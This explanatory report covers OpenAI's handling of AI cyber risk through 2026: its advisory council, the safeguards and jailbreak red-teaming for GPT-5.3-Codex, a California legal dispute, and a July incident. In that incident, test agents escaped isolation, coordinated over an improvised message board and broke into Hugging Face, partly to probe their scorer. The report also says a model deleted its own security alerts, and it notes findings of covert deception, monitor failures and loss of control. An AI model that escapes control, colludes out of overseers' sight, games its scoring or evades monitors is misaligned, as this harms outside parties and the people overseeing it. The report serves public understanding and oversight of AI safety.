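The Frontier Risk Council was to bring in "experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners" to work closely with OpenAI's teams, first on cybersecurity and later on other dangerous abilities. Its members would advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse, and OpenAI said it would use what it learned from them directly in its tests and safeguards.

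Outside defenders could help draw that boundary. The wording of a dual-use request may not reveal its purpose, but people who do this work every day may know which requests are routine and which would be strange coming from a real defender.

The council would only advise. OpenAI's post gave it no power over releases and no right to publish its advice or see models before release. Techzine's *OpenAI warns of cyber risks posed by new AI models* went further than the post, describing a "central role" for the council in reducing the threat.

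Two other bodies, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, have formal roles in these decisions. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Since 2024, it has had the power to delay a release over safety concerns.

The committee already had cybersecurity experience when OpenAI announced the council. Its four members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command (Fortune, 2025). The committee's membership is public, and the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano when he joined in September 2026.

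OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it would share more about the Frontier Risk Council "soon". Searches on 6 December 2026, almost a year later, found no list of members, no record of a meeting and no published advice. By contrast, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published eight weeks before the December post, announced another advisory group and introduced its members.

The council is also absent from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, although OpenAI says there that it may ask independent experts to help the Safety Advisory Group assess a release. The August and September 2026 headlines on OpenAI's *Security* news page don't mention the council either, although OpenAI was then announcing its first Critical cyber model and responding to the Hugging Face break-in.

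The council may still have met. OpenAI may consult its members privately, since advice about weaknesses in its safeguards could help attackers if it became public. But OpenAI could confirm that the council has met, or say that other arrangements have replaced it, without revealing anything useful to attackers. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the council has influenced any test or safeguard.

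### First reactions

Some security practitioners saw the warning as a reason to focus on basic protections. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, argued that AI might speed up attacks but that the best defence was still "nailing the fundamentals first". Installing patches quickly, one of those fundamentals, cannot stop a zero-day exploit. Other basics still help, because an intruder who gets into one computer can do less damage if that computer has few privileges and little access to the rest of the network.

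Abbott also said that models able to develop zero-day exploits had "dramatically lowered" the barrier to entry for criminals. His claim went further than OpenAI's. The company was preparing for such models but had not yet classified any of its own as High.

Allan Liska, a threat analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, was more sceptical. He told SC Media that it was important "not to overhype the threats". He said his firm had seen criminals and state hackers make more use of AI, but that organisations following best security practice could handle everything it had seen. OpenAI could reply that its warning was about future models, and Liska allowed that the situation might change. His reassurance also doesn't cover the many organisations that fail to follow best practice.

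Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* said the warning surprised "exactly no one". Even if so, by saying publicly that it expected its models to become dangerous, OpenAI made it harder to plead ignorance later. The planning rule also gave outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to.

Michael Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, complained in the same article that AI companies were trying to build guardrails "while the car is already moving". He wanted organisations to be able to detect AI-powered attacks immediately, whatever the companies did. OpenAI, however, was preparing safeguards before any of its models had reached High. Bell's advice still holds even if those safeguards work perfectly, because attackers can use another company's model. OpenAI similarly said in its post that misuse might be possible with any leading model.

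John Carberry of the security firm Xcape welcomed the plan because it did not depend on "magical filters". He saw it as standard defence in depth, in which several layers of protection make up for one another's failures. The post did not include measurements of how well OpenAI's layers worked. The November card had one relevant result, which was that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every request in a set of malware-related test cases developed by OpenAI's own experts, though refusing obvious requests for malware is easier than judging dual-use ones.

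## The first model treated as High, and the disputes that followed

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the December warning. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it had no "definitive evidence" that the model deserved the rating. But the model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three cyber tests, so the company could no longer rule the rating out and applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

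### Mixed test results

GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional CTF challenges. On CVE-Bench it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran each of the 34 tasks three times, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of consistency, which CVE-Bench is meant to measure. If that decision rested on CVE-Bench alone, the two models were rated differently because of this gap.

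The gain was clearer on Cyber Range, where the new model passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), compared with 8 (53%) for GPT-5.2-Codex and 9 for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its new passes included the scenario with an unreliable connection, which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed in November.

In two scenarios, the model also found secrets that OpenAI's test system had exposed by mistake. In one, it used them to delete the security alerts it had set off, and then finished the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar things without success. OpenAI had not meant its test system to be a target, but this was not disobedience, because the scenario was about getting past defences.

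Irregular found no general improvement. Its average success rates were:

| Type of task | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Irregular did not run all the models in the same software, so small differences mean little. It also gave GPT-5.3-Codex a harder test, CyScenarioBench, in which a model must plan a multi-stage attack, choose between routes and recover when something goes wrong. The model solved none of the challenges. This result is the best evidence that it fell short of High, and it explains why OpenAI wrote of "treating" the model as High.

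### Safeguards and their failures

OpenAI trained the model to help fully with ordinary security work, to hold back the riskiest dual-use details and to refuse to harm other people's systems. A fast program also checks conversations for anything about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges how dangerous it is. OpenAI can send risky requests to a weaker model. It also tracks each account over time and can warn the user, restrict access or ban the account.

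On deliberately difficult cases, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous responses. However, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were dangerous. Ordinary traffic is easier to judge, but real attackers are rarer there, which tends to raise the share of false alarms. OpenAI listed false alarms as a risk because they can slow its reviewers in finding a real attacker.

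Expert testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the monitor. They used 1,375 of those hours to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get forbidden answers to every request in a test set. They found 6 complete ones and 14 that worked on most of the requests. In the other 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases where the monitor failed to block something it should have blocked.

OpenAI concluded that getting past the monitor takes a lot of effort. Each complete jailbreak took 229 hours on average, but OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups were faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak. With up to 200 tries at each request, it got forbidden answers to 77.8% of the requests in a set OpenAI supplied.

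If all the requests were equally hard, that result would mean a success rate of less than 1% per try. An attacker would then need more than a hundred tries, on average, to get one answer, and each try would give OpenAI a chance to notice the account. This was part of OpenAI's case for releasing the model despite the known jailbreaks. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI keeping banned users from returning under new names, and the company listed such returns among the remaining risks.

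OpenAI had said in December that outside experts would try to break through all its safeguards together. The two campaigns in the system card were narrower. They concentrated on the reasoning model, and the testers worked with models older than GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

A monitor that is wrong about most of what it flags will often hinder defenders. To address this, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as the model. Anyone who logged in could at first use the model's riskier security abilities, subject to monitoring, but frequent users had to verify their identity to keep access. The program covers work such as testing a client's defences, looking for flaws and taking malware apart to see how it works. Members who repeatedly ask for help with harmful actions can lose their access.

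Under this design, identity checks fall mostly on the heaviest users, many of whom are probably professionals. An attacker who needs only one exploit might never use the model enough to face a check, so the monitor would have to catch them. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming at launch, but that OpenAI delayed full API access, which would let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

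OpenAI also opened an invitation-only tier for security teams that needed more capable or less restricted models. In April 2026 it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted security professionals, and later GPT-5.5-Cyber. Approved users could also get fuller use of the general models.

By September, OpenAI was providing its most sensitive access through Daybreak. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited its new model to defensive tasks such as reviewing code and blocked it from creating exploits. It planned to give trusted Daybreak users more access later.

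OpenAI's controls delay defenders and make them depend on the company's approval. OpenAI warned at the launch that the controls might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. The approval rule for the Codex Security scanner drew a similar complaint in July. If Joshua Saxe is right that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, turning away a real defender does serious harm. A small open-source project may also find it harder than a large security firm to prove that it deserves trust.

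### The dispute under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It lets large AI developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to publish and follow them. Five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, was accusing OpenAI of breaking this law.

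The Midas Project accused OpenAI of rating the model High without putting safeguards against misalignment in place. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for these safeguards when the company uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under the heading "Evading the rules".

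OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In the model's system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it. He had read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

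OpenAI's rule makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour is unlikely to carry out a secret plan to copy itself to another computer. But SB 53 holds companies to what they have published. If a company can explain what its framework meant in the same document that announces a release, the public cannot know beforehand what the framework requires.

The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests, such as TerminalBench, and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

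Some evidence in OpenAI's own system card supports the Midas Project's position. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work on hard security tasks. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". These observations make it harder to say that the model lacked autonomy, though they don't show that it could work against its developers for days without being noticed.

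OpenAI was much more cautious about hacking ability than about autonomy. It applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability was High. It also could not measure autonomy well, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason to omit the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model and took the results as a sign that the model was rarely misaligned. But it checked the records only afterwards, and acknowledged that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found some covert deception by the model, but little. It also found that the model, when told to sabotage AI research, was better at it than any model it had tested before.

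The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The February claim was still in dispute in July. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had added other claims and now alleged at least three violations, each with a possible penalty of up to $1 million.

The new allegations concern the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. This complaint is easier to check than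 the one from February because it depends on whether the tiers exist and whether OpenAI had to publish them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a flaw in a given piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had therefore told the agents to hack the software they were given, but not Hugging Face.

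Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

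Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also puts much of the blame on hopeless tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join.

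The independent investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They stood by their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

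OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. The company had also left its monitoring of agents' reasoning off for these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Since then, it has required such monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

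### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation.

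The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. It matters how serious the other incidents were, and the state says OpenAI has refused to provide the details.

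The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. It said it traced the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. By either account, the agents had been attacking outside systems for days before OpenAI understood what was happening.

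In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs' difficulties may show that the problem is hard, but they do not rebut the charge that OpenAI ran these tests without enough supervision. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

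### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by models

OpenAI's warnings in 2025 were mainly about people who might misuse its models. Most of the safeguards it announced with them, such as refusal training, account bans and identity checks, were meant to prevent misuse by customers. In the Hugging Face case, there was no malicious customer, and the agents were running inside OpenAI.

The break-in confirmed what OpenAI had said about hacking ability. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws and combined them to attack a real company, close to what the December post had described. But the warnings had not prepared the public for an attack that nobody ordered. OpenAI had considered that possibility by February, when it wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that strong hacking ability could remove an obstacle to a model sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere, though it considered misuse the more immediate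 risk.

The main model in the incident was unreleased, and the tests ran without many of the usual protections, so the incident does not show that customers could easily have made OpenAI's public products do the same. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. OpenAI measured this itself, on one test, but the result suggests that the missing protections mattered.

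The break-in weakens OpenAI's defence for later models, but it does not prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different and older model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the agents at Hugging Face "clearly" had long-range autonomy, and he asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could still argue that a test does not count as large-scale internal use under its framework. If so, the framework does not cover a situation in which OpenAI's models turned out to be dangerous.

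### From High to Critical

The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had already passed High and reached Critical, the next level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The Preparedness Framework says OpenAI will stop developing such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

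Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models at Hugging Face had met this standard. Johnston agreed on a plain reading but conceded that the phrase about every severity left room for doubt. OpenAI responded in August that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models as High, and that GPT-6 Astra, for which it could not rule out Critical, had played no part in the attack. This did not settle how it would rate the unreleased research model that had led the attack.

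OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model "meets our Critical threshold" and that, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The system card (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's first model to reach that level. This time, OpenAI did not describe the rating as a precaution.
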